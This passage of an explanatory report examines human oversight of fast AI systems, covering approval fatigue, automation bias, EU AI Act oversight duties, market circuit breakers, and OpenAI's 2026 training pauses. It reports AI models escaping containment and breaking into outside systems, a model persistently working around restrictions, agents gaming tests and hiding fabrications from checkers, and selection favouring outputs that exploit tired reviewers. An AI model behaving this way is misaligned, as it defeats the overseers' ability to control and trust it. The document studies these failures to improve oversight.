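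Skilled and alert reviewers can also be overloaded. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, users had let the agent act without asking because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. As people get used to confirmation prompts, they also begin to approve without looking. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that both Anthropic and Perplexity, an AI search company, regard this approval fatigue as a core vulnerability.

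Even a reviewer who spots a problem may find it easier to approve the output. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, gives the example of a doctor who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst after an AI tool has flagged it as probable cancer. To override the tool, the doctor must document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the tool is right, the doctor is open to blame. Accepting the output takes less work, but the patient may undergo an unnecessary procedure.

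Under enough pressure, people may use a machine to do the review. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a report by the news site 404 Media that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. A developer who trains a reward model on such grades believes they are human judgements, but some are another model's preferences.

### Relying on the system's own account

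Reviewers of fast systems usually see a summary, a command or an explanation rather than the work itself, and the same system often produced it. In 31 of the file-handling reports, the approval prompt gave users too little information to decide. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

Explaining an AI's recommendations can make them less useful to reviewers. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) describes a field experiment by Lane and colleagues in which people screened ideas with AI advice. People made better decisions with bare recommendations than they did alone. They did not do better than alone when the recommendations came with written justifications, even though they followed them more often.

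The effect may depend on how much the reader knows. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a test of an AI skin-diagnosis tool with nearly 800 people. The tool's fluent explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. By those figures, the explanations improve laypeople's accuracy on average if the AI is right more than about 62% of the time, but a reviewer's job is to catch the cases where it is wrong. The physicians in the study did not show this pattern.

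### How oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising AI agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone using an agent has to pursue their own goal while checking the agent's plans, reasoning and use of tools. Because most approvals are routine, people come to decide quickly and out of habit, and they do not easily switch to careful thought when an unusual request arrives.

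Mitchell and colleagues cite a study of experienced developers who supervised coding agents. These developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. An engineer who made the second assumption would have approved the tick-box program. Mitchell and colleagues also cite signs of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and research showing that people prefer and trust models that flatter them. Their position paper reports no new experiment, and some of the evidence is preliminary or self-reported. The individual mechanisms have better support than the claim that they reinforce one another in people who supervise agents.

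According to this argument, selection can also favour agents that exploit reviewers' weaknesses. Developers often train and evaluate agents on what users approve. Tired reviewers approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, so training can favour agents that write them. Suppose half of the faulty programs in a generation come with a plain description and half with a reassuring one, and reviewers reject 80% of the first kind but only 20% of the second. Reassuring descriptions then outnumber plain ones four to one among the faulty programs that get through. If the survivors' descendants inherit the style, the ratio is 16 to one after two generations and 64 to one after three. This can happen without anyone intending it, and the approval rate rises throughout.

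Mitchell and colleagues divide the remedies between developers and the organisations that deploy agents. They want developers to add friction where it matters, for instance by asking people to record their own view first or to state the assumption behind an approval. They also want developers to specify what an agent may do without asking, group related actions so that people can review them together, and let software check whatever needs no judgement. Monitoring could reveal when review times fall while approval rates stay the same, or when a reviewer stops asking for more information. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data against the people it is meant to support.

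They think deploying organisations should schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks, and have them regularly do the underlying work without AI. Reviewers need expertise in the subject and should not benefit from approving what they review. Organisations should also drop targets for output volume, since these reward people for not looking closely.

Mitchell and colleagues argue against the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as the systems change. They accept that better explanations and logs are necessary, but argue that these won't solve the problem, since people rarely study explanations closely and no interface can relieve a reviewer's fatigue. They also dispute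 the claim that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary, because one of the main methods of alignment is training on human preferences, which poor oversight corrupts. This last argument is weaker against alignment methods that do not rely on people's approvals.

### When approval is the only choice left

In all these failures, a person sees a choice and makes it badly. But even a person with good judgement may have nothing to choose between, because the software has already discarded the alternatives. Some writers on AI oversight call this decision-space erasure. They distinguish triage, which narrows many options under time pressure, from judgement, which asks whether to do something at all. The failure occurs when the result of triage replaces judgement, which makes the person's approval a formality.

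In the sorting example, suppose the engineer reads in a single line on a screen that the new program passes all 1,000 tests and runs more than five times as fast as the next best. The engineer can approve or reject it, but rejecting it means that nothing ships this week. The screen does not show the 50-millisecond program, which works. A better explanation of the tick-box program might expose its fault, but would not show the engineer that a working alternative exists.

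Reviewers can lose the chance to consider alternatives even if no one hides anything. It is enough that the interface shows only the top-ranked option, the deadline discourages reopening the search, and the procedure asks for approval but accepts no counter-proposals. One test is to ask which options nobody could have proposed or defended under the existing procedure. The problem matters less for emergency systems that have to act faster than anyone can deliberate, and for continuous control, where nobody could list the alternatives.

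The argument about decision-space erasure explains how systems can fail, but not how often they do. Most candidates that a fast search discards are worth discarding, and people could not look at them all anyway. But the mistakes are hard to detect because, as *Innovating with Generative AI* points out, nobody builds a rejected idea, so nobody observes how it would have performed. A model trained on past screening decisions therefore inherits the screeners' biases. The suggested remedy is to have AI make the strongest case for each idea before people score it. In a search over programs, reviewers could also include some discarded programs in their sample.

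### When reviewers catch the fault

People who review an AI's output can trust it too much or too little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found over-reliance or related biases in ten of them. In others, clinicians dismissed alerts or distrusted the AI, sometimes after seeing it make a few errors within its expected range. A measure that simply makes reviewers more suspicious may therefore only replace over-reliance with undue distrust.

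The physicians in Schlicker and colleagues' experiment were more accurate than the AI in the three blocks where it was unreliable. The UK AI Security Institute's 2026 *Incident Report* describes a human reviewer who refused a harmful code change from an AI agent, but the institute warned that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, people with more experience of AI agents approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often. They may be giving less attention to routine requests and more to what the agent is doing.

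Of the conditions that help people review well, expertise has the most support. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as beginners, and fluent explanations did not affect physicians the way they affected laypeople. Bainbridge writes that operators notice abnormal readings in the variables they use for their own work but may miss them elsewhere. This suggests that people review better when they still do some of the work.

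### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this task must be able to:

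- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely with a button or a similar procedure.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this in areas such as policing and border control.

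These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The EEAS statement *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

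Article 14 deals mainly with two of the four tests of meaningful participation, information and authority. It sets no minimum time per decision and no limit on how many decisions one person may oversee. It treats automation bias largely as something for overseers to be aware of. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. The physicians' results support this criticism, since being told that a system can err does little to help someone who doesn't notice its errors. Article 14 applies only while a system is in use, so it does not cover the selection process that produced the system.

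### Design choices with some support

The most common recommendation is to ask people for fewer approvals. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares, as an illustration, a safeguard that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. By the three-hundredth routine request, the reviewer is clicking "approve" automatically and lets a malicious action through, even though the second safeguard looks safer. An experiment suggests, however, that reducing the number of requests is not enough by itself.

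In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who were asked about every action still let through about 40% of the overreaching ones. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money. This reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but about 60% of the overreaching actions went through. This group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved most of the overreaching actions when asked. The number of prompts matters less than whether the rules settle the easy cases and whether people examine the rest.

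People also need to know which cases to focus on. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which participants oversaw an AI that graded students' tests. Most of them began by regrading every test, which would be impossible at computer speed. Some then proposed concentrating on cases where they expected the AI to do worse, such as unusual answers and tests with zero or full marks.

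Reviewers need information that does not come from the system under review. They can compare an agent's summary with the raw log of its actions, or see the files a command will change as well as the command itself. For the sorting program, an engineer could test it on a few lists that the search had never used. Lane and colleagues' result also suggests withholding written justifications, at least until the reviewer has looked at the evidence. Reviewers can also form an independent view by judging first, but the physicians' experiment shows that people may abandon that view as soon as they see the AI's.

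Mitchell and colleagues suggest that when an organisation plants faults to test its reviewers, a missed one should trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. A few planted faults give only a rough estimate of a reviewer's detection rate. A reviewer who catches 18 of 20 may have a true rate anywhere between about 68% and 99%. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. Telling reviewers straight after each planted fault that it was a test should reduce that risk.

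Protected time has the longest record of support, since it follows from the half-hour limit that Bainbridge cited. She also suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator, to keep up their skills. Both measures take time away from reviewing. If the ten reviewers who could examine 120 candidates an hour spent half of each hour on other work, they would examine 60. To keep the same coverage, their employer would have to hire ten more people or halve the speed of the process.

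## Slowing, pausing and stopping the process

An operator can run a process more slowly throughout, pause it at planned points for review, or stop it in an emergency. Halving the speed gives reviewers twice as long for each candidate without new staff, but it also doubles the wait for a result. Lo and Zhao say that part of the central challenge is to preserve people's ability to limit the speed of AI's evolution.

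| Measure | What triggers it | Who decides | What people can learn meanwhile | What restarts the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower rate | Nothing, since it applies from the start | Whoever plans the run | More about each candidate | Nothing has to, though someone may raise the rate if reviewers keep up |
| Scheduled pause | A date, a number of generations or a milestone such as a release | Reviewers who can withhold approval | How the candidates have changed since the last pause, and how they do on tests the process never used | The reviewers' approval |
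| Emergency stop | An alarm or a person's suspicion | Whoever is on duty, or an automatic rule | What went wrong and how far it spread | Evidence that the fault is gone or the alarm was false |

Slowing the process usually adds more time than pausing or stopping it. At ten seconds per generation, the sorting run would complete 500 generations in 83 minutes. At one generation an hour, it would need almost 21 days. If it ran at full speed but paused for an hour after every 50 generations, it would finish in under half a day. If reviewers caught a fault at a pause, the run would have to repeat at most 50 generations, which would take about eight minutes of computing.

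Computer engineers faced a similar question when they had to decide how often a long calculation should save its state in case the machine failed. John Young's approximation from 1974 also gives a rough answer for reviews. If each pause takes a time $C$ and faults arise on average once in a running time $M$, the interval that wastes the least time is

$$T = \sqrt{2CM}$$

With one-hour reviews and a fault every 50 hours, the best interval is ten hours, or 3,600 generations of the sorting run. If the process runs ten times faster and the fault rate per generation stays the same, a fault arises every five hours, and the best interval drops to about 3.2 hours. Reviewers then meet three times as often, but each review has to cover more than 11,000 generations. The formula assumes that every review finds every fault and that the only consequence of a fault is repeated computing. People need to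 pause the process more often when a fault can do harm outside the run.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets have the best-documented history of automated processes that run too fast for their supervisors to keep up. On 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5 to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulate US futures and share trading, reconstructed the day in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

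At 2:32 p.m., a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. An earlier sale of the same size, in which people and several algorithms took price and time into account, had lasted more than five hours. This one took about 20 minutes.

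The program's rule used high volume as a sign that there were plenty of buyers. But high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period, they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

At 2:45:28, an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds because further trades would have moved the price too far. During the pause, selling pressure partly eased and buyers returned. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to rise. This is good evidence that a very short pause can help, although one case cannot prove that the pause caused the recovery.

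The pause did not cover individual shares, where trading firms' own pauses made things worse. Many firms had set their systems to stop when prices moved sharply, so that staff could check the data and decide whether to continue. This was prudent for each firm, but so many stopped that few real offers remained. Some orders were filled at placeholder quotes as low as a cent or as high as $100,000. In 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of moments before, and the exchanges and the industry's regulator later cancelled them.

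The automatic rule worked without anyone knowing the cause of the crash, because it depended only on the price. Nobody could have diagnosed the cause in five seconds. The two agencies took almost five months to publish their account. In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large orders he meant to cancel, which they said had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year.

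### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, or roughly $10 million a minute. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused an old setting, which on the eighth server activated old code that no longer recognised when an order was complete. While handling 212 customer orders, the system made over four million trades in 154 stocks.

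Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that named the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. After trading began, employees tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code on those servers too. The firm had no procedures for responding to such an incident.

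People had to understand the fault to repair it, and they had misunderstood it. They would have needed to see only that something was badly wrong to disconnect the whole system. An emergency stop therefore works best when it shuts down the whole system and is used before anyone diagnoses the fault.

### Faster than anyone can react

Some market events end before a person could press a button. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Johnson and colleagues (2013) counted 18,520 crashes and spikes in US share prices between 2006 and 2011, more than a dozen per trading day. In each, a price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds. They note that a chess grandmaster takes about 0.65 seconds just to realise that she is in trouble. The pattern of event sizes changed at around this duration, which they interpret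 as a shift to a market where only machines interact.

That interpretation is open to dispute. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) attributes such events mainly to the aggressive use of one type of order, which sweeps through the offers on several exchanges at once, and to the rules that allow it. Either way, only a rule someone had set in advance could have interrupted these events.

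Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, wanted to remove the reward for speed instead. Exchanges process orders one at a time as they arrive, so when a price moves in Chicago, the first computer to act on it in New York takes the profit. Firms spent heavily on being faster than one another, and the typical opportunity shrank from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit per opportunity hardly changed.

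They propose holding an auction at short intervals, such as every tenth of a second. All orders that arrive within an interval count as simultaneous, and all trades in an auction take place at the same price. If $\delta$ is a firm's lead over its rivals and $\tau$ is the interval, the lead matters only when news arrives in the last $\delta$ before an auction, which happens a fraction $\delta/\tau$ of the time. With an interval of a tenth of a second, a lead of a tenth of a millisecond would matter in about one case in a thousand.

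Batch auctions show how a fixed schedule can weaken the incentive to rush, although a tenth of a second between auctions is too short for people to deliberate, so they don't restore human supervision. If AI developers could release models only on four fixed dates a year, a developer that finished a week before a rival would get an earlier release date about one time in 13. US regulators have not required batch auctions for ordinary share trading, and Taiwan's stock exchange, which used to match orders every few seconds, switched to continuous trading in 2020.

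### The rules that markets use now

Regulators have since added several automatic limits. The main ones cover the market as a whole, single shares and individual firms.

| Rule | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| US market-wide halt | The S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% below the previous day's close | Share trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is already late in the day |
| US market-wide closure | The index falls 20% | Share trading ends for the day |
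| US single-share pause | A share's price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a band around its recent average, typically 5% either way for large companies | Trading in that share stops for at least five minutes and reopens with an auction |
| US market access rule | An order exceeds preset credit or size limits, or looks like a mistake | The broker's system has to block the order before it reaches an exchange |
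| EU rules on algorithmic trading | An emergency at a trading firm | The firm must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once |

US stock exchanges halt trading when the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and they did so on four days in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The trigger, the length of the halt and the procedure for resuming trading are public beforehand, so nobody has to argue for a halt while prices are falling.

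A known trigger can also cause the rush it is supposed to prevent. In January 2016, China began halting stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closing the market for the day after a 7% fall. On two of the first four trading days, trading halted and resumed, and investors who feared being locked in sold until the fall reached 7%. Regulators then suspended the rule. AI developers who expected a limit on training might hurry to start their largest runs before it took effect.

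### Where selection differs from trading

Pausing a selection process helps only if people use the pause to change something. If the process restarts with the same candidates and criterion, it continues as it would have without the pause. A market pause can help even if the exchange does nothing, because new buyers can arrive and correct the price, but a paused selection process has no such outsiders.

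A market crash is also easy to notice because it appears in the price, which everyone is watching, whereas a selection process with a misspecified criterion goes wrong while its score improves. An operator could instead pause the run whenever the score improves implausibly fast. In the sorting example, the best time fell from 100 to 60 milliseconds in the first generation, then to 9 in the second. A rule that paused the run whenever the time more than halved would have stopped it at the tick-box program. The rule would also interrupt real breakthroughs, and it would miss a cheat that gained only 10%.

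While a mistake is confined to the run, it can be easier to undo than a mistake in a market, because people can delete the lineage and return to a saved version. Once it has spread outside the run, undoing it can be much harder than in a market, where an exchange can cancel a trade after the fact. Nobody can reliably recall a model whose weights are already on other people's computers, or reverse what an agent has done to someone else's system.

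An exchange can stop all trading in its own market, but no organisation has the authority to stop all AI development, and each company can pause only its own runs.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI has given the most detailed public account of stopping AI training over safety. In July 2026, during an internal security test, its models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by immediately pausing its leading models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI then examined each type of work individually before deciding whether to let it resume.

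In August, the company announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It was responding to the break-in and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach its highest category of cyberattack capability. Staff used the time to strengthen and attack-test the research systems and to extend monitoring. The largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller ones tested how models behaved. Safety and alignment work was first in line to move to the new, more secure systems, so the delay did not affect all work equally.

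If a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the same document gives the safety, security and research teams 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Uncertainty therefore leads to a pause, whereas at Knight it led to 45 minutes of further trading.

A month later, an incident showed how far practice could lag behind. On 20 September, a research model contacted an outside chatbot from a training environment that was supposed to be offline, and the run continued for two and a half hours after a person began looking into the alarm. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that an automatic shutdown should have ended the run but failed, so someone had to stop it by hand.

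OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. During the pause, staff investigated the cause and added blocks in two independent layers, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). TechSpot reports that the conditions for restarting were that the fixes worked and that further adversarial testing was complete. The model involved did not qualify. OpenAI planned to train a new one from scratch, with improved alignment, because closing the network gap would not have changed what the model had learned to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, explains how the company now handles such risks.

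### Stopping within 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the company's central system for halting research work. The system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of someone deciding to intervene. It covers all research jobs in which a model produces output, including those that generate answers for training. It also stops that output if the system itself fails, so the jobs don't continue unsupervised.

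The stop acts on the shared system that runs the models, so researchers do not need to write a stop function into their own programs. 日本時事新聞 attributes the 35-second delay to stored permissions. Machines check whether a job may continue, then reuse the answer for a short time before checking again. OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero.

Thirty-five seconds is about 250 times shorter than the two and a half hours in September, but in the sorting run it would still allow three more generations. More importantly, the time is measured from the decision to stop, so a faster halt doesn't shorten the time before that decision. In one case, OpenAI has removed people from the decision. When monitoring detects that a training job has reached the internet, the job stops automatically while security staff are being called.

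Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has already done. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for outside developers building on its models, warns that monitoring runs alongside the agent, so an action may be complete before the monitor identifies a concern. It tells developers to review any changes the agent has already made.

### Review before wider use

Pauses are easiest to schedule just before a model gains more access. 日本時事新聞 describes OpenAI's three-stage process, with a safety review of the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage.

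- In research, the model works in an isolated environment. OpenAI relies mainly on that isolation and on monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm.
- In staff use, the model can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before this stage, staff test the model's alignment and how easy it is to monitor, partly by replaying records of earlier coding work.
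- In public release, anyone may use the model, including people who want it to do harm. OpenAI runs more evaluations first, and outside organisations test the most capable models.

An internal safety group may examine the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. These people work for the company or sit on its board, so they have authority but little independence from the organisation that wants to release the model.

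The reviews sometimes block a model. On 28 September, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised security concerns. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that the company had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

Limited use can also reveal faults that tests overlook. Earlier in the year, OpenAI staff had begun using a model that could work by itself for very long periods. In a passage quoted on the blog thezvi, OpenAI reports unwanted behaviour that its evaluations had not captured. Earlier models had returned to the user when they met a restriction, but OpenAI found that this one often kept trying and looked for ways around it. OpenAI paused access, which was worthwhile because it used what it had seen to build better evaluations.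 It also strengthened the model and its safeguards, then restored access under monitoring.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the same day as the Astra delay, proposes a similar checkpoint during training. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that AI can yet match the rigour of those industries.

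### A legal limit on pace

In these cases the developer decides when to slow down. A draft US law, the SAFE AI Act, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in December 2026 by the AI policy publication Transformer. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, which would give officials some of the information they would need to use that power.

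As of 4 December 2026, the proposal was a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, and most of its provisions would start 18 months after it became law. A limit on capability growth also requires a way to measure capability, and developers could learn to satisfy whatever measure is used. A company might keep its models' scores low on the official tests while the models improved at things the tests leave out.

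### Is slowing worth it?

The best argument for pausing is that a computation, unlike surgery or a flight, can usually stop partway without losing progress. A developer can save a model's weights and training state and resume from the same point weeks later. Pausing still costs money, because the computers stand idle or need other work, but the cost is limited and predictable. If the run is sealed off from the outside world, a fault inside it also does no harm while people think.

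Competition weakens this argument, because a pause does not stop a company's rivals. 刘's article for the Chinese news service Yicai, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026), notes that OpenAI announced its August pause while investors were disappointed with its growth. OpenAI's quarterly revenue was $6.7 billion, compared with more than $11.5 billion at its rival Anthropic. Anthropic did not pause, and argued that its safeguards already prevented the behaviour that might call for a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic had once agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, but softened that language in February.

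A joint pause would remove the disadvantage. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea with staff in September. Agreement with rivals may be hard to reach, and it may also be legally risky, because competitors who agree to hold back products can break antitrust law. TechSpot reports that public calls by Altman and Anthropic's chief executive to slow down had already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes combining collective action by developers with government measures, which could both permit a joint pause and enforce it.

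The triggers for pausing AI training are also much less clear than those in markets, where anyone can check whether an index has fallen 7%. OpenAI said that training would resume only when it was "confident" of additional safeguards, and that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar", but outsiders could not see what the bar was. 刘 reports that some readers suspect laboratories could cite safety to explain a training run that was simply going badly. Publishing the conditions for stopping and restarting would help, and would also make it harder for a company to drop its own rule when it became expensive.

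Extra time can also be wasted. A slower run with a wrong criterion reaches the same error later, and reviewers who spend a pause rereading the scores that the process already optimised are unlikely to find anything new. They need a specific task, such as running tests that the process never used or comparing the winners with discarded candidates. OpenAI's pauses included such tasks, which are a better reason to think the pauses helped than how long they lasted.

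Finally, someone or something has to notice the fault. Pausing a run preserves the existing evidence but produces no more, and some faults appear only in use. Suppose a model does something harmful once in every 10,000 hours of work. If staff use it for 1,000 hours a week, they have about a 10% chance of seeing the behaviour in the first week. The chance rises to about a third after a month and takes about 30 weeks to reach 95%. For rare faults, limited use during the delay, with close monitoring and a working way to stop the model, is therefore better than a complete halt.

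## Who controls which AI systems are copied

A developer that gives a new model to its staff but not to the public is deciding how widely to copy it. Decisions like this make up a second selection process, which works on finished AI systems rather than candidates in a single run. Biologists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how firm human control of this process is and what would happen if people lost it.

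### The conditions for evolution

In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection. Members of a population have to differ, the differences have to affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring have to inherit those differences. Since the conditions don't mention genes or living things, they can apply to software that can be copied.

AI systems meet all the conditions for selection to some degree. Anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them like any other file. Developers create variation by training a model further, merging it with another or rewriting its instructions, and later versions inherit the changes. Some versions gain more users than others. At almost every step, though, a person does the copying or has given permission for it.

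In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that AI development in a competitive economy will meet Lewontin's conditions, and that selection will then favour selfish systems. By selfish he meant behaviour that spreads a system's own traits at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, examines his argument. In his account, companies and armed forces adopt the most effective agents to keep up with their rivals. An agent that only avoids being caught breaking the law has more options than one that never breaks it, so it tends to do better. When agents have gone months without needing correction, their owners drop the checks to save money. Because software copies far faster than organisms reproduce, this could happen quickly.

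### Breeding instead of blind selection

Boudry and Friederich (2025) accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also meets them, yet breeders have often selected dogs for meekness and obedience, and people kill aggressive dogs or stop them from breeding. Selfishness is the usual result only when selection is blind, with nobody choosing. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks starts from the broad definition of natural selection, which includes breeding, and draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection.

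In a framework by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, evolution can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. AI development is some way from the standard biological case. Companies borrow ideas from their competitors, so lines of descent become tangled. Engineers can redesign a system from scratch, whereas organisms mostly change in small steps. The most important difference is that people with some foresight decide what to keep. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, which makes house cats a doubtful case, since most choose their own mates. Current AI is domesticated by this standard, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild.

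Boudry and Friederich stress that domesticated AI systems are not necessarily safe. If an army bred AI systems to be as lethal as possible, those systems would also count as domesticated. They also don't assume that competition always has good results. They note that aviation and nuclear power became safer in competitive industries, but only because customers, regulators and courts punished unsafe designs. They grant that AI has many more uses than a reactor, and so many more ways to fail, and that its makers understand it less well. Breeders coped with similar ignorance for thousands of years, although they occasionally produced poisonous crops, such as some potatoes.

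This is a good reply to the claim that competition must produce selfish AI, but it gives less reason to expect that people will get the traits they select for. A breeder can reject an aggressive dog because aggression is easy to see, but some software faults interfere with their own detection. Agent 114 in the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the markers that would have exposed its fabrications, and so got the best score under a criterion that people had written.

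That case is also relevant to Boudry and Friederich's argument that deception cannot explain where an AI's selfishness came from, because an AI would hide selfishness from its breeders only if it was already selfish. But a trait can undermine people's control over selection without any motive behind it. If a code change happens to stop a checker from detecting problems, and the checker's score determines which agents become parents, the change will tend to spread. This would not by itself make an agent seek power, but it would weaken the control that domestication depends on.

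### Breeder and ecosystem settings

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, were more worried in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) on 20 April 2026. The title refers to AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. The distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings is theirs, and they argue that human control erodes in an ecosystem.

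Their evidence about ecosystems comes partly from digital evolution experiments. The Brighter Side's *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes two of them. In Tierra, which the biologist Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago, small programs with no assigned goal copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved that skipped the resource-intensive steps of copying and relied on neighbouring programs for what they lacked. The hosts evolved resistance, and then other programs evolved that exploited the parasites. Cooperative programs also appeared, but cheats later spread among them. A later system, Avida, kept each program in its own protected memory and rewarded it for solving logic problems. Competition between hosts and parasites in Avida repeatedly led to more complex programs.

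The experiments show that selection can produce cheating in very simple programs without intelligence or intent. They do not show how likely today's AI is to enter such a setting. Boudry notes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that Tierra was open only in the sense that nobody imposed a selection criterion, since its programs never left their enclosure.

So the two parts of the breeder definition, setting the criterion and controlling reproduction, can come apart.

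| System | What decides which versions spread | Whether anyone can stop all the copying |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Benchmarks that researchers chose | The researchers can |
| Tierra | Competition for memory and processing time | Whoever runs the computer can |
| Model that a company runs on its own machines | The company's tests and its customers' choices | The company can, unless someone has taken the weights |
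| Model whose weights anyone may download | The choices of many users and developers | Nobody can |
| AI that copies itself without permission | Whatever helps it spread | Only someone who finds every copy can |

The second column matters for which traits emerge, and the third for whether people can undo a mistake. In Tierra, people had stopped choosing which programs were copied, but they could still switch everything off. When a model is freely downloadable, nobody can withdraw it, even though people make all the choices about copying it.

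Müller and colleagues also doubt that breeding AI is much like breeding animals. In a caption reproduced in HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they argue that breeders have selected animals and plants for traits that do not affect people's ability to control the organisms' reproduction. Breeding cows to give more milk, for example, does not make them better at escaping. But developers select AI for cognitive ability, and a more capable system may be harder to control.

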